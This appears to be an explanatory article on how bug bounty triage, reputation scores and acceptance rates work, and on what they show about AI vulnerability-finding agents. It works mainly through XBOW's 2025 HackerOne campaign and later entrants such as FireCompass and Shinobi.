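# Bug bounty results as evidence of what AI agents can do in finding vulnerabilities

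## How bug bounty reports are judged and paid

A bug bounty program is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws in its systems. Software companies, banks and government departments run these programs, often through a platform, which is a company that publishes the program's rules, receives the reports and passes on the money. HackerOne, one of the largest platforms, publishes its scoring rules in some detail. Before a report is paid, it must pass triage, a review in which the platform or the program decides whether the flaw is real, new, in scope and serious.

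Since 2025, some of the competitors have been AI agents. HackerOne uses "hackbot" for AI assistants as well as agents, but in the narrower sense a hackbot is an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities with little or no human steering. Hackbots' reports go through the same triage as everyone else's, so people who had no part in building the agent judge its work. Reports called "accepted" have not all received the same verdict.

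### One report, from submission to payment

Suppose a researcher, Mara, opens an account at an online shop run by an invented company, Larkfield. She notices that she can view any customer's invoice if she requests it by number. Each invoice includes the customer's name and home address.

A program can reject a real flaw because of where it is or what type it is, so Mara first has to check the scope, Larkfield's list of the systems it wants outsiders to test. HackerOne's *Defining Scope* explains that the program states, for each system on the list, whether it accepts reports and, separately, whether it pays for them. It can also cap the severity, because a static marketing page, for example, may have nothing on it that could justify a "critical" rating. GitHub's *Scope* includes every subdomain of the company's main site except those it names, such as its blog. Programs also exclude some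 types of finding. HackerOne's *Standard Ineligible Findings* covers findings such as missing cookie settings, links that forward visitors elsewhere without further harm, and publicly catalogued flaws for about 30 days after a patch comes out.

The shop is in scope, and Larkfield pays for bugs found in it. Mara writes up the steps to reproduce the bug, attaches a demonstration, proposes a severity and submits the report, which now has the status "new".

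If Larkfield buys HackerOne's triage service, an AI system looks at each report first. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, it does so within 5 to 15 minutes and then either forwards the report to the analysts who validate reports, leaves it for a human intake analyst, or acts alone by asking for more information or closing the report. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), HackerOne's head of operations, says the agents handle close to 50% of all reports, limited to clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates. If the researcher comments on an automatically closed report, it goes back to a person. HackerOne ramped up these closures between July and September 2026, so the verdicts on hackbots' work in 2025 predate them.

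Mara's report goes to a human analyst, who follows her steps and sees the invoices. The analyst writes a summary for Larkfield, suggests a severity and an award from its price table, and moves the report to "pending program review".

From here Larkfield's own staff decide. Companies differ in how much their staff recheck. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells the code-hosting company's engineers to "trust but verify" the platform's triagers, but it also says that they usually trust the first validation and don't necessarily repeat it unless the impact or severity is unclear. GitHub's *How is the bounty reward determined?* tells researchers who suspect that a bot rejected their report that one of the company's own security engineers triages every submission. An accepted report may therefore rest on either one or two independent reproductions.

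Larkfield's staff also look for earlier reports of the same flaw. GitLab's staff search both past HackerOne reports and the company's internal list of known problems, so "duplicate" can mean either that someone else had already reported the flaw or that the company already knew about it. Nobody had reported the invoice flaw, so Larkfield marks the report "triaged" and hands it to its developers.

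The next step is to rate the flaw's severity, which largely determines the payment. Most programs start from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how hard the attack is and how much damage it does. Packt's *Tip No. 5* lists the bands as low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* then adjusts the inputs, and several of the adjustments apply to Mara's report. Anyone can sign up at the shop, so the attack counts as needing no privileges. It counts as easy if invoice numbers run in sequence, but as hard if they are long random strings and Mara can't show a reliable way to obtain them. Because the flaw exposes the home addresses of a large share of customers, the rating should be critical regardless of the calculated score. A count of an agent's "critical" findings therefore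 depends on these conventions and on any exceptions in individual programs' policies.

The number of reports also depends on convention. If Mara had found the same missing check in seven places in a small application, Larkfield would, under HackerOne's standard, pay in full for the first three and offer a single discretionary bonus for the rest. If four places in a large application each needed a separate repair, Larkfield would owe four full bounties.

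Larkfield awards the bounty. Under its terms for researchers (HackerOne, 2026), HackerOne typically sends Mara the money within ten business days of having both the funds and her payment details. A company can pay before it fixes the flaw. GitLab, for example, pays part of the award at triage for medium severity and above, and after 30 days it may pay an approved award before anyone has confirmed a fix. Once Larkfield has fixed the flaw, the report becomes "resolved". If Mara had disputed the outcome, she would have had to go through HackerOne's mediation team first.

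In April 2026 HackerOne said it had confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, which is a useful baseline when an operator quotes an acceptance rate for an agent.

The states below come from HackerOne's *Report States* page, and the points come from that page and HackerOne's *Reputation*. Intigriti, a competing platform, uses similar states.

| State | What it means | Effect on the finder's reputation |
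|---|---|---|
| New | Nobody has validated the report yet | None |
| Needs more info | Reviewers cannot reproduce the flaw or see its impact; after 30 days the report closes as informative | None |
| Pending program review | The platform's triagers have validated the flaw; the program's staff have yet to decide | None yet |
| Triaged | Reviewers have accepted the flaw and passed it on for repair | +7, provisionally |
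| Resolved | The program has dealt with the flaw | The +7 stands |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the program already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible flaw with a security effect | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, or is abusive or advertising | −10 |

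In rare cases, a program later reclassifies a "triaged" report as "duplicate" or "informative", and the reporter loses the seven points. "Informative" is the hardest state to interpret because programs use it both for out-of-scope reports and for flaws they acknowledge but have decided not to fix. GitHub closes reports in its listed ineligible categories as "not applicable", which deducts points, while another program might close them as "informative", which is neutral.

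A valid report is one that reviewers accepted at triage as a real, in-scope flaw. Anyone quoting a figure for valid reports has to say whether it includes duplicates. A duplicate report still shows that the finder could detect a real flaw, even though the program already knew about it.

### Programs that do not pay

Many organizations accept vulnerability reports without offering money. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) tells finders where to send a report, what they may test, and that the organization won't take legal action against them. HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* identifies incentives as the main difference between VDPs and bug bounties, with VDPs typically offering thanks and recognition. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) runs a shared VDP platform for federal agencies, which can add paid bounties if they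 fund the payouts themselves.

Totals of accepted reports often combine bug bounty programs with vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs), which don't pay for reports. Triagers review VDP reports in much the same way, so acceptance is still evidence that a flaw was real. It is weaker evidence of the flaw's value, because nobody paid for it. A finder who wants many accepted reports may also face less competition in VDPs.

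### How outcomes become scores

HackerOne condenses a finder's history into three numbers. Reputation is a running total. It starts at 100, cannot fall below zero, and moves with the points in the table plus a bonus for each bounty. The bonus depends on how the bounty compares with the program's own average:

- +50 for a bounty at least one standard deviation above the program's mean
- +25 for any other bounty above the mean
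- +15 for one at or below the mean, but by no more than one standard deviation
- +10 for anything lower, and provisionally for a program's first ten bounties

Suppose Larkfield's bounties average $1,000 with a standard deviation of $600, and Mara receives $2,000. Her bounty is more than one standard deviation above the average, so she gains 50 points on top of her 7. The same $2,000 from a program with a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $2,000 would add only 10. Reputation therefore reflects how a program ranks a finding against its other findings, and an outsider can infer little from it about the dollar amount.

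Reputation also increases with the number of accepted reports. Ten accepted reports with bounties in the lowest band earn 170 points, almost the same as the 171 points for three in the highest band. HackerOne's main leaderboard ranks accounts by total reputation. XBOW, a company with an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, reached the top of the US reputation ranking in 2025.

HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines the other two numbers, which are both averages. Signal is the average reputation per report from triage outcomes alone, on a scale from −10 to 7. Impact is the average reputation per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50. HackerOne calculates each only after more than three reports or bounties. Programs can use Signal as an entry requirement. The software project Node.js, for example, asks for at least 1.0 but lets newcomers submit a limited number of reports without it.

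HackerOne leaves duplicate, informative and self-closed reports out of the average it uses for Signal, so Signal doesn't measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. A finder with ten resolved reports, ten duplicates, ten informatives and one "not applicable" would have a Signal of 5.9, close to the maximum, because only eleven reports count and they total 65 points. Only ten of the 31 submissions gave a program something new to fix. A hackbot that submits in bulk can therefore have a high Signal and still create a lot of work for triagers.

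### The types of flaw

Bounty records usually sort findings by vulnerability class, meaning the type of flaw. The classes that matter most for AI agents are these:

- Cross-site scripting (XSS): a site lets an attacker's text into a page as code, and other visitors' browsers run it.
- SQL injection: text from a user reaches the database as part of a command, so an attacker can read or change stored data.
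- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): an attacker makes the server send requests of the attacker's choosing, often to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach.
- XML external entities (XXE): software that reads XML, a format for structured data, follows a reference planted in an attacker's file and may hand over private files.
- Path traversal: an attacker manipulates a file name so that the server opens files outside the intended folder.
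- Remote code execution: an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. The name describes a consequence, and many different flaws can lead to it.
- Open redirect: a link on a trusted site forwards visitors to any address an attacker picks.
- Cache poisoning: an attacker gets a harmful response into a store of ready-made pages, which then serves it to other people.
- Insecure direct object reference (IDOR): an application fetches a record by its identifier without checking that the user has a right to it. Mara's invoice flaw is an IDOR.
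- Broken access control: any missing or faulty check on who may see or do what. IDOR is one variety.
- Business logic flaw: every step works as programmed, but a user can combine the steps in a way the business never intended, such as redeeming one voucher twice.

### Why an outside verdict is attractive, and what HackerOne asked of hackbots

The usual way to measure an AI agent is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks whose makers hold the answers. The makers of a security benchmark know where the flaws are, so they can compute recall, the share of existing flaws that the agent finds. They can also run the same test on other agents. But they chose the flaws themselves, the solutions may be in the model's training data, and sometimes the company that built the agent also built the test.

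Bounty programs differ on each of these points. Larkfield's staff did not build the agent, and accepting its report costs them money. The target is a live system with whatever defenses its owner has added. For an original finding, no reviewer knew of the flaw until the report came in, so the agent cannot have memorized a published solution to it.

PropertyGPT, an early hackbot for checking the programs that move money on blockchains, detected 26 of 37 known flaws and attack incidents. It also found 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which earned $8,256 in bounties. *Welcome, Hackbots*, by HackerOne co-founder Prins, relays both results from the tool's operators. The first is a recall of 70% on selected cases. The second shows that the tool can find flaws people will pay for, but it doesn't show what share of flaws the tool finds, because nobody knows how many it missed. The second test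 also can't be repeated under the same conditions once the owners have fixed the flaws.

HackerOne formally admitted hackbots to its platform in February 2025, in an announcement by Prins that set four rules. Hackbots must follow each program's policy and HackerOne's code of conduct. Operators are responsible for what their hackbots do. They can collect bounties just as they would for flaws found by traditional means. Finally, hackbots "must not operate in a fully autonomous manner—yet", so a human expert has to investigate, validate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submission. HackerOne has since removed the "yet" from its *Code of Conduct* but still requires human review.

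Because of that last rule, triagers see only the agent findings that a person chose to submit. The acceptance rate therefore measures the agent and the reviewer together. If the reviewer discarded nine false alarms for every report submitted, the triagers would not know. Only the operator can say what share of the raw findings the reviewer discarded.

HackerOne now marks company-run accounts as businesses and can rank them separately from individuals. But according to HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts*, it has no separate registration for AI agents, so the label doesn't show which reports came from software. Most reports also stay private. The code of conduct forbids finders to publish vulnerability details without the program's approval, even from duplicate, informative and not-applicable reports. An outsider can look up an agent's reputation on the leaderboard, but usually has to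 rely on the operator's account of how it was earned.

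## Counting an AI agent's accepted reports: XBOW on HackerOne in 2025

In June 2025 XBOW published a count of each triage outcome for more than a thousand reports that its agent, also called XBOW, had produced for programs on HackerOne. The agent's success rate, calculated from these counts, ranges from 12% to 72% depending on what the calculation includes.

### From exercises to live programs

According to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, previously led GitHub Next, GitHub's research and development division. The company started with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string. A solver either has the string or doesn't, so scoring needs no judgment. The first exercises came from established training providers, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top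 1*. A language model may already have seen the solutions to well-known exercises, so XBOW also wrote its own. Waisman (2025), the company's head of security, gives their number as 104 in *XBOW on HackerOne*.

XBOW next tested its agent on real programs with public source code. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a conference talk by one of XBOW's researchers, describes the process. The company went through about 25 million repositories on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and used popularity figures and a language model to pick out realistic web applications. It then ran the agent against each application 100 times for each of several types of flaw. Because XBOW controlled these copies, it could plant canaries, secret strings that only a successful attack could read. It also let the agent read the source code. At the time of the talk, XBOW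 had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of about 650 more. Finding the maintainers and sending them the reports was the hardest part to automate.

On HackerOne's live programs, the agent had no source code or planted strings and faced whatever defenses the owners were running. XBOW was already trying the agent on these programs in late 2024. In early 2025, Prins quoted the company as saying it had reached 11th place in the US ranking, with 65 reports since September, 20 of them critical.

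On June 24, 2025, XBOW announced that it had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, with nearly 1,060 submissions. Two days later, Abdullahi (2025) reported in *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* that the company had just raised $75 million.

In an August post, Waisman announced that the agent had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and that XBOW was ending the campaign. The company had wanted to know whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, and Waisman considered the question "decisively answered". XBOW would now concentrate on testing customers' software before release, but would keep using HackerOne to try out experimental features.

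### The published counts

XBOW gave these figures in the June announcement:

| Outcome | Reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | Accepted |
| Triaged | 303 | Accepted |
| New | 33 | None yet |
| Pending program review | 125 | None yet |
| Duplicate | 208 | Already known |
| Informative | 209 | No action needed |
| Not applicable | 36 | Rejected |
| Total | 1,044 | |

The total is about 16 short of the "nearly 1,060" reports that XBOW said it had submitted. The company may have rounded up, or the missing reports may have been in HackerOne's "needs more info" state, which is absent from its list. The gap could not change any of the rates below by much more than a percentage point.

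The company's own figures are a better source than press accounts, which garbled them. Abdullahi gave 132 resolved reports instead of 130, left out the 33 new ones, and listed the 36 not-applicable reports as "considered applicable". Anyone working from that article could easily count those 36 rejected reports as accepted.

### Working out the rates

By the day of the count, programs had accepted 130 + 303 = 433 of the 1,044 submitted reports, or 41%. Unread reports count as failures in this figure, so it can rise over the following months as programs work through their queues, even if the agent doesn't change.

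Excluding the 33 new and 125 pending reports leaves 886 that programs had decided on. They accepted 433 of these, or 49%. A company considering whether to admit hackbots to its program should look at this rate, because the other 51% took up reviewers' time and gave the program nothing new to fix.

Duplicates count as failures in both calculations, although the agent had usually found a real flaw. Adding them to the accepted reports gives 641 out of 886, or 72%. This rate is the closest to how often the agent was right that a flaw existed. It is more relevant to someone running the agent on their own systems, where it doesn't matter whether someone else would have reported the flaw first. It may be slightly too high, because a report can also duplicate one that a program rejected. HackerOne deducts five points for that kind of duplicate.

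Counting only resolved reports gives the lowest rate, 130 out of 1,044, or 12%. This is the share of submissions that had led to a finished repair, and it depends at least as much on the programs as on the agent. XBOW said that most of the 303 triaged reports were in VDPs, which had acknowledged the flaws but not resolved them. A low resolved rate is therefore weak evidence that the reports were wrong.

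The final acceptance rate also depends on the 158 undecided reports. It would stay at 41% of all submissions if programs accepted none of them, and reach 57% (591 of 1,044) if programs accepted them all. The upper half of that range seems more likely because HackerOne's own triagers will normally have validated the 125 pending reports, though some of those could still turn out to be duplicates.

In April 2026, about 25% of findings across HackerOne were confirmed as exploitable. Both of XBOW's rates for decided reports were higher. The comparison is rough because the platform's figure is from a year later and its "confirmed" may not match the definition used for either XBOW rate.

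### The same agent in different programs

An overall rate also hides large differences between programs. In a Hacker News discussion of the announcement, which frontpage reproduces, one commenter looked up XBOW's record program by program. At Walt Disney, 22 of 24 closed reports (92%) were valid, but at AT&T only 3 of 43 (7%) were, even though the same people reviewed the agent's work.

Dolan-Gavitt replied that many of the closures were due to program policies. Some programs refuse flaws in third-party products, even ones they host, some refuse whole vulnerability classes, and duplicates are hard to avoid. Other commenters added that Disney pays no bounties, while AT&T pays up to $5,000 and excludes much more. If they were right, the agent did best with the program that paid nothing. Two programs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that XBOW's 49% depends on which programs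 it chose. An operator could raise its acceptance rate by avoiding strict programs, without improving the agent.

### Whether every submission was confirmed

In the same announcement, XBOW wrote that program owners had confirmed all of its submissions and accepted them as "real, actionable security issues". This is inconsistent with its own counts. Programs had closed 209 reports as informative and 36 as not applicable, a total of 245, or 28% of the reports with a final verdict. Another 158 had no final verdict. XBOW also wrote of "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities, a few paragraphs before giving the figure of nearly 1,060.

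XBOW said that its own team had withdrawn most of the not-applicable reports among the 245, and that many of the informative ones conflicted with program rules, such as a ban on cache poisoning reports. In the Hacker News thread, Dolan-Gavitt defended the narrower claim that all the reported vulnerabilities were real, on the grounds that each report came with an executable proof.

If all 209 informative reports described real flaws that the program's rules excluded, then 850 of the 886 decided reports, or 96%, were technically correct. If none of them did, the figure stays at 72%. The true figure is somewhere in between, and XBOW's word "many" doesn't narrow the range much.

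A working proof also can't establish that an agent has found a vulnerability, because it shows only how the software behaves, and the owner may want it to behave that way. Dolan-Gavitt gives an example from the open-source stage, where many applications for home storage devices deliberately let the user read any file on the machine. An agent can prove that it read a file through one of these applications without having found a vulnerability.

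So XBOW could have claimed that about 72% of the decided reports described flaws that programs recognized, and that it believed most of the rest were technically sound. That would still have been a good result for 2025.

### The severity figures

XBOW also reported that, over the previous 90 days, program owners had classified its submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were high or critical, and 59% were medium.

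It's unclear which reports these are. They add up to 885, more than twice the number that programs had accepted in the whole campaign. The accepted, duplicate and undecided reports together come to only 799, so at least 70 of the rated reports must have been informative or not applicable, even if the 16 missing from the list of outcomes were all rated. XBOW might have counted the 886 decided reports, since the totals differ by only one, but then the 90-day limit is hard to explain.

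Finders on HackerOne propose a severity when they submit a report, so some of the ratings may be XBOW's own, left unchanged by the program, though this is a guess. In any case, the figures don't show that programs accepted 54 critical flaws from the agent. Some of the 54 reports may have been marked as duplicates or informative, or may still have been waiting for a decision.

The share of critical findings seems to have fallen as the campaign grew. XBOW described 20 of its first 65 reports (31%) as critical, compared with 6% in the June figures. XBOW didn't say who rated the early reports, but if the same people rated both sets, the drop would suggest that the agent reached first place mainly by submitting many more of the less severe findings.

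### What people did in the campaign

XBOW called the agent "fully autonomous" and said that it required no human input. From the company's own account and de Moor's interview with CyberScoop, people nonetheless worked on the campaign at several points:

- They decided where to send the agent. HackerOne's programs cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than XBOW could afford to attack. Its staff built software that scored them on signs such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages. The software also compared the text and screenshots of sites, so that the agent wouldn't waste time on copies of the same one.
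- They read program rules. Language models did part of this, and people corrected the results by hand. They still missed some rules, and a program that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.
- They started each run by giving the agent a web address and sometimes extra information such as login details.
- They adjusted the agent when it got stuck. If a task took more than 100 attempts, de Moor said, engineers would step in to make the agent more efficient.
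- They reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne's rules required.

It is fair to call the middle of this process "fully autonomous", because once the agent had a target, it explored the site, chose its attacks and built the exploit without a person directing it. But the published counts are results of the whole campaign, including the work before and after that stage.

The choice of targets probably affected how many flaws the agent found for a given amount of computing, but it couldn't make a false finding true. Reviewers could have removed false findings before the triagers saw them, but perhaps not many, because the agent's findings had already passed automatic checks, which XBOW calls validators. De Moor put the false-positive rate at between 0% and 10%, depending on the type of vulnerability. If that rate applies to the findings that reached the reviewers, they would have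 removed at most about 120 false ones to end up with 1,060, and the agent would deserve most of the credit for the accuracy.

Reviewers might also have dropped findings that were real but dull. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), an essay by a former security researcher who was building a competing company, raises this possibility. A commenter in the Hacker News thread also pointed out that XBOW hadn't given the number of findings its staff had to review, or the share that turned out to be real. Programs closed more than 200 of the submitted reports as informative, many of them, by XBOW's account, because of the programs' own rules. This is some evidence that reviewers weren't screening hard for what each program would accept, since they should then have caught a good number of those reports.

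HackerOne uses the word "autonomous" just as loosely. In a press release about its 2025 results, it said that fully autonomous agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports, although its rules required a person to confirm each finding. The total is still useful as an outside check on XBOW's count. XBOW's 433 accepted reports would make up about three quarters of it. Including duplicates brings XBOW's count to 641, which is probably more than HackerOne's total. This suggests that HackerOne left duplicates out or counted over a different period.

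### What first place rewarded

HackerOne's *Leaderboards* defines the country ranking by the reputation that an account gains over a chosen period. It includes only people and companies that have selected the country in their profile. First place in the US therefore meant that XBOW had gained more reputation over the period than any other account that had selected the US. The ranking doesn't measure earnings, and *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* puts XBOW's total bounties since February 2024 at less than $40,000.

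XBOW's 433 accepted reports earned it up to 3,031 reputation points, at seven points each, not counting any points from bounties. Some may have earned nothing, because HackerOne gives no reputation for reports to its "Essential" VDPs. XBOW lost at most 85 points on its unsuccessful reports. Informative reports carry no penalty, and neither do not-applicable reports that the finder withdraws. XBOW had withdrawn most of its 36 not-applicable reports, so it could have lost five points each on at most 17.

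These rules favor finders who submit many reports. Even if every failed report were closed as not applicable, a finder would break even with five accepted reports out of twelve, because the five would earn seven points each and the seven failures would lose five points each. When most failures are closed as informative instead, almost any acceptance rate raises the score. An agent that can test thousands of sites therefore has an advantage over a person who spends three weeks on one difficult flaw.

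In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins points to the platform's two averages, Signal and Impact, as a safeguard against this. But Signal leaves out duplicate and informative reports, so XBOW's Signal would have been high. If HackerOne counted only the 130 resolved and 17 not-applicable reports, XBOW's Signal would be (130 × 7 − 17 × 5) / 147, or 5.6 out of a possible 7. Including the triaged reports would raise it to about 6.5.

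Impact is more informative here. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW had a score of around 17. The article calls this a reputation score, but it must be Impact, which HackerOne averages over bounties, because a leading account's reputation would be far higher. An account would score about 17 if it had sixteen bounties somewhat below a program's average, at 15 points each, and one far above it, at 50. Most of XBOW's paid findings were evidently ordinary by the standards of the programs that paid for them.

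### The dispute over volume and impact

Prins drew the same conclusion in the interview. Some people make a living from many small bugs and others from a few critical ones, and XBOW resembled the first group. Prins said such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. Prins thought they would struggle with flaws in a company's workflow, because an AI would have to understand what the application was for.

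Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart, Electronic Arts and the US government, looked at the badges on XBOW's profile, which show the types of flaws it has found. Koran saw data leaks, cross-site scripting and other flaws that automation can find, and called them "surface material" compared with in-depth attacks.

De Moor disagreed and said the company would publish examples of more complex bugs in the following weeks. XBOW published several in July. In one, the agent found a way to make a server send requests but couldn't see the responses, and it worked out how to use this flaw to recover private files one byte at a time. The June announcement had also mentioned a previously unknown flaw, affecting more than 2,000 machines, in a widely used product for remote access to company networks.

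These examples are a partial answer to Koran, because an agent that can extract a file byte by byte is doing more than matching known patterns. But XBOW picked the examples, so they don't show how common such findings were among its thousand reports. The Impact score is better evidence of that, and it supports Prins. However, the score covers only paid bounties, so it leaves out any serious flaws XBOW reported to programs that don't pay, which received a large share of its accepted reports.

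More than a year later, HackerOne's position had changed little. Kara Sprague told Zorz (2026), in the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that AI was good at finding familiar types of bug at scale but less reliable when a weakness depended on how a business operates. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this view because its business depends on companies continuing to pay a crowd of researchers, and XBOW had an equally plain interest in the opposite view.

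### Separate rankings for companies

Other users of the platform objected to the comparison because XBOW was a funded company competing with individuals. Prins's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* describes HackerOne's plan to split the rankings in response to such feedback. HackerOne dates the change to August 5, 2025, when visitors could begin to view separate rankings for individuals and "collectives". Prins told CyberScoop that the reason was XBOW's staff and venture funding, and that many hackers used AI.

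HackerOne advertised the change as making human and AI contributions easier to tell apart. But a freelancer who runs an agent is still listed as an individual, and a consultancy that does everything by hand would be listed as a collective.

The split also means that since August 2025 a company can claim first place in a ranking that contains no individuals. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* reports that in early 2026 mostly the same freelancers as before topped the bug bounty leaderboards, many of them now using AI for part of the work.

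### The AI entrants of 2026

Several companies have since announced high rankings for their agents. The Singapore firm behind HACKBOX.AI said in *AI Penetration Testing Tool HACKBOX.AI Secures First Place in HackerOne's Q4 Rankings* (2026) that it had led HackerOne's overall rankings in the last quarter of 2025. The press release contains no report counts, so outsiders can't do any of the calculations above.

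FireCompass, a security company, ran its agent on HackerOne from April to July 2026 and published a full breakdown of how its reports fared. Of the 150 reports it filed in the second quarter, programs had resolved 6 and triaged 13. Another 58 were duplicates, 49 informative and 6 not applicable, and 18 were still open.

| Rate | XBOW, to June 2025 | FireCompass, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
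| Accepted, of all reports | 41% | 13% |
| Accepted, of decided reports | 49% | 14% |
| Accepted or duplicate, of decided reports | 72% | 58% |
| Resolved, of all reports | 12% | 4% |
| Accepted, if programs accept every open report | 57% | 25% |

FireCompass's acceptance rate was less than a third of XBOW's, but most of the gap disappears if duplicates are counted as correct findings. Three quarters of the flaws that FireCompass's agent correctly identified were already known, against about a third of XBOW's. FireCompass attributes this to its own staffing: it paid for only one shift of human review a day, so findings waited in the queue while competitors filed the same bugs. There were probably also more agents looking for the same flaws by then. Either way, the acceptance rate fell for reasons that have little to do with whether the agent can find a vulnerability.

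These 19 accepted reports were enough for third place that quarter in a US ranking limited to businesses and web applications. In the following quarter, up to July 17, FireCompass was also ahead of XBOW in the ranking for high and critical findings. Companies can choose among many such filtered rankings, which HackerOne recalculates daily and resets every quarter.

Shinobi is the most recent AI company to announce that it led a HackerOne ranking. It was first in the business ranking on August 10, 2026. The company says that programs accepted more than 80% of its reports and marked the rest as duplicates. Its breakdown by type adds up to 161 findings, a small fraction of XBOW's total. If these figures are complete, no report was marked informative or not applicable, and none was still undecided, a result that neither XBOW nor FireCompass came close to.

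Shinobi's staff checked every finding by hand and submitted mainly the high and critical ones. Part of the improvement over XBOW may therefore come from the people who decided what to send.

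## How far a triage verdict can be trusted

A triager who accepts a report has judged the flaw to be real, in scope, new and worth fixing. Failing any one of these tests is enough for a rejection, and the label often doesn't show which one the report failed. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons why HackerOne reviewers had closed reports about leaked information. The label "Informative" alone covered twelve reasons, including problems that nobody could reproduce, flaws in other companies' software, and valid findings with too little impact to act on. An acceptance is therefore stronger evidence about what an agent can do than a rejection is.

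### Real flaws that fail on the other questions

Suppose an agent proves that it can poison the cache of Larkfield's shop. If Larkfield's rules exclude cache poisoning, as some programs' rules did in XBOW's campaign, its staff will close the report as informative. The report then counts as a failure for the agent, even though the shop's customers are still at risk.

One bug bounty program can accept a report of a flaw in third-party software while another rejects it. XBOW's agent found a cross-site scripting flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' remote-access product. The company confirmed the flaw in *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS*, credited XBOW and released fixed versions. In *VDP BugBytes* (2025), the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) urged everyone running GlobalProtect to update. Yet a company that uses GlobalProtect could reject a report of the same flaw on its own servers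 without breaking its program's rules. Under GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, for example, flaws inherited from software that GitHub builds on are out of scope, and finders should report them to that software's maintainers. GitHub may make exceptions if a flaw substantially affects its systems and customer data.

A flaw counts as new only if no one else has already reported it. If someone had reported the invoice flaw an hour before Mara, her same report would have been a duplicate. The program pays only the first valid reporter, an arrangement that *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) calls winner-take-all.

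A triage verdict depends partly on whether the company thinks a flaw is worth fixing. GitHub knows that outsiders can find out whether an email address or username is in use, but has accepted the risk for the sake of its users' experience, so it would reject even an accurate report of this.

Whether a behavior counts as a flaw can even depend on what the owner intended, as with the home storage devices that let users read any file. GitHub Actions deliberately gives users' code full administrator rights on GitHub's machines, so an agent that ran commands there would only be using the service as intended.

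### Real flaws that reviewers rejected

In 2024 a 15-year-old researcher named Daniel reported a flaw in Zendesk, a customer service tool, that let outsiders read the support tickets of companies using it. A HackerOne triager rejected the report because the attack relied on forged email, which Zendesk's policy excluded. Daniel asked for someone at Zendesk to review it, and Zendesk upheld the rejection. CX Today's *Hacker Exposes Zendesk Security Flaw, Accesses Confidential Customer Info* quotes a reply in which the company conceded that unauthorized access to tickets was "a serious matter" but pointed to its list of findings that don't qualify for a bounty.

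Daniel then discovered that the flaw also gave access to companies' internal Slack workspaces. He reported this to the companies one by one and earned more than $50,000 from them. Zendesk now asked for the details, confirmed the problem and fixed it about two months after the original report. It still paid him nothing, saying he had broken the disclosure rules by telling its customers.

Two reviews had reached the same verdict, but the second added little support for it because both applied the same exclusion. The reviewers also hadn't seen the flaw's worst consequence, which Daniel found only after the rejection. They seem to have treated a rule about which flaws Zendesk would pay for as a rule about which flaws it needed to know about. The flaw now has an official catalog entry, NIST's *CVE-2024-49193* (2024), but the entry's references are Daniel's post and discussions of it, so Zendesk's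 repair and the other companies' payments are better evidence that the flaw was real.

Demands for proof can also lead to wrong rejections. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys. Triagers closed its reports of leaked private keys as informative because they wanted a demonstration that would have amounted to an attack. For the same reason, a hackbot that stays within the rules will sometimes be unable to prove a real flaw.

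It's hard to say how common such errors are. Of the 24 bug hunters interviewed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), 16 recalled disagreeing with a program's evaluation, usually over validity, severity, duplicate status or permission to publish. Eight said that program staff had misunderstood reports, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. One admitted to sometimes forgetting to read the whole scope. The interviews covered different topics and nobody asked the programs for their side, so these numbers aren't error rates. But in a separate survey of 159 hunters, dissatisfaction with programs' responses ranked second among 16 challenges, behind slow or missing replies.

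Appeals correct only some of these errors. A platform can mediate but generally can't overrule the program. Eight interviewees viewed mediation negatively and five viewed it positively. Four thought platforms favored the companies that pay them.

### Harmless behavior that reviewers accepted

Errors in the finder's favor leave fewer traces, because a finder who is paid for a harmless quirk won't appeal, and the company may never learn that its fix was unnecessary.

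Zheng and colleagues describe two reports that show how hard these errors are to identify. Both concerned clickjacking, in which an attacker's page invisibly loads a real site to capture a visitor's clicks, and their demonstrations were nearly identical. Palo Alto Software, a maker of business-planning tools unrelated to Palo Alto Networks, accepted one report and fixed the problem. The open-source project Kubernetes closed the other as informative because a captured click couldn't change anything sensitive. Palo Alto Software may have paid for a harmless finding, or a captured click may have mattered on its site, in which case both verdicts could be right.

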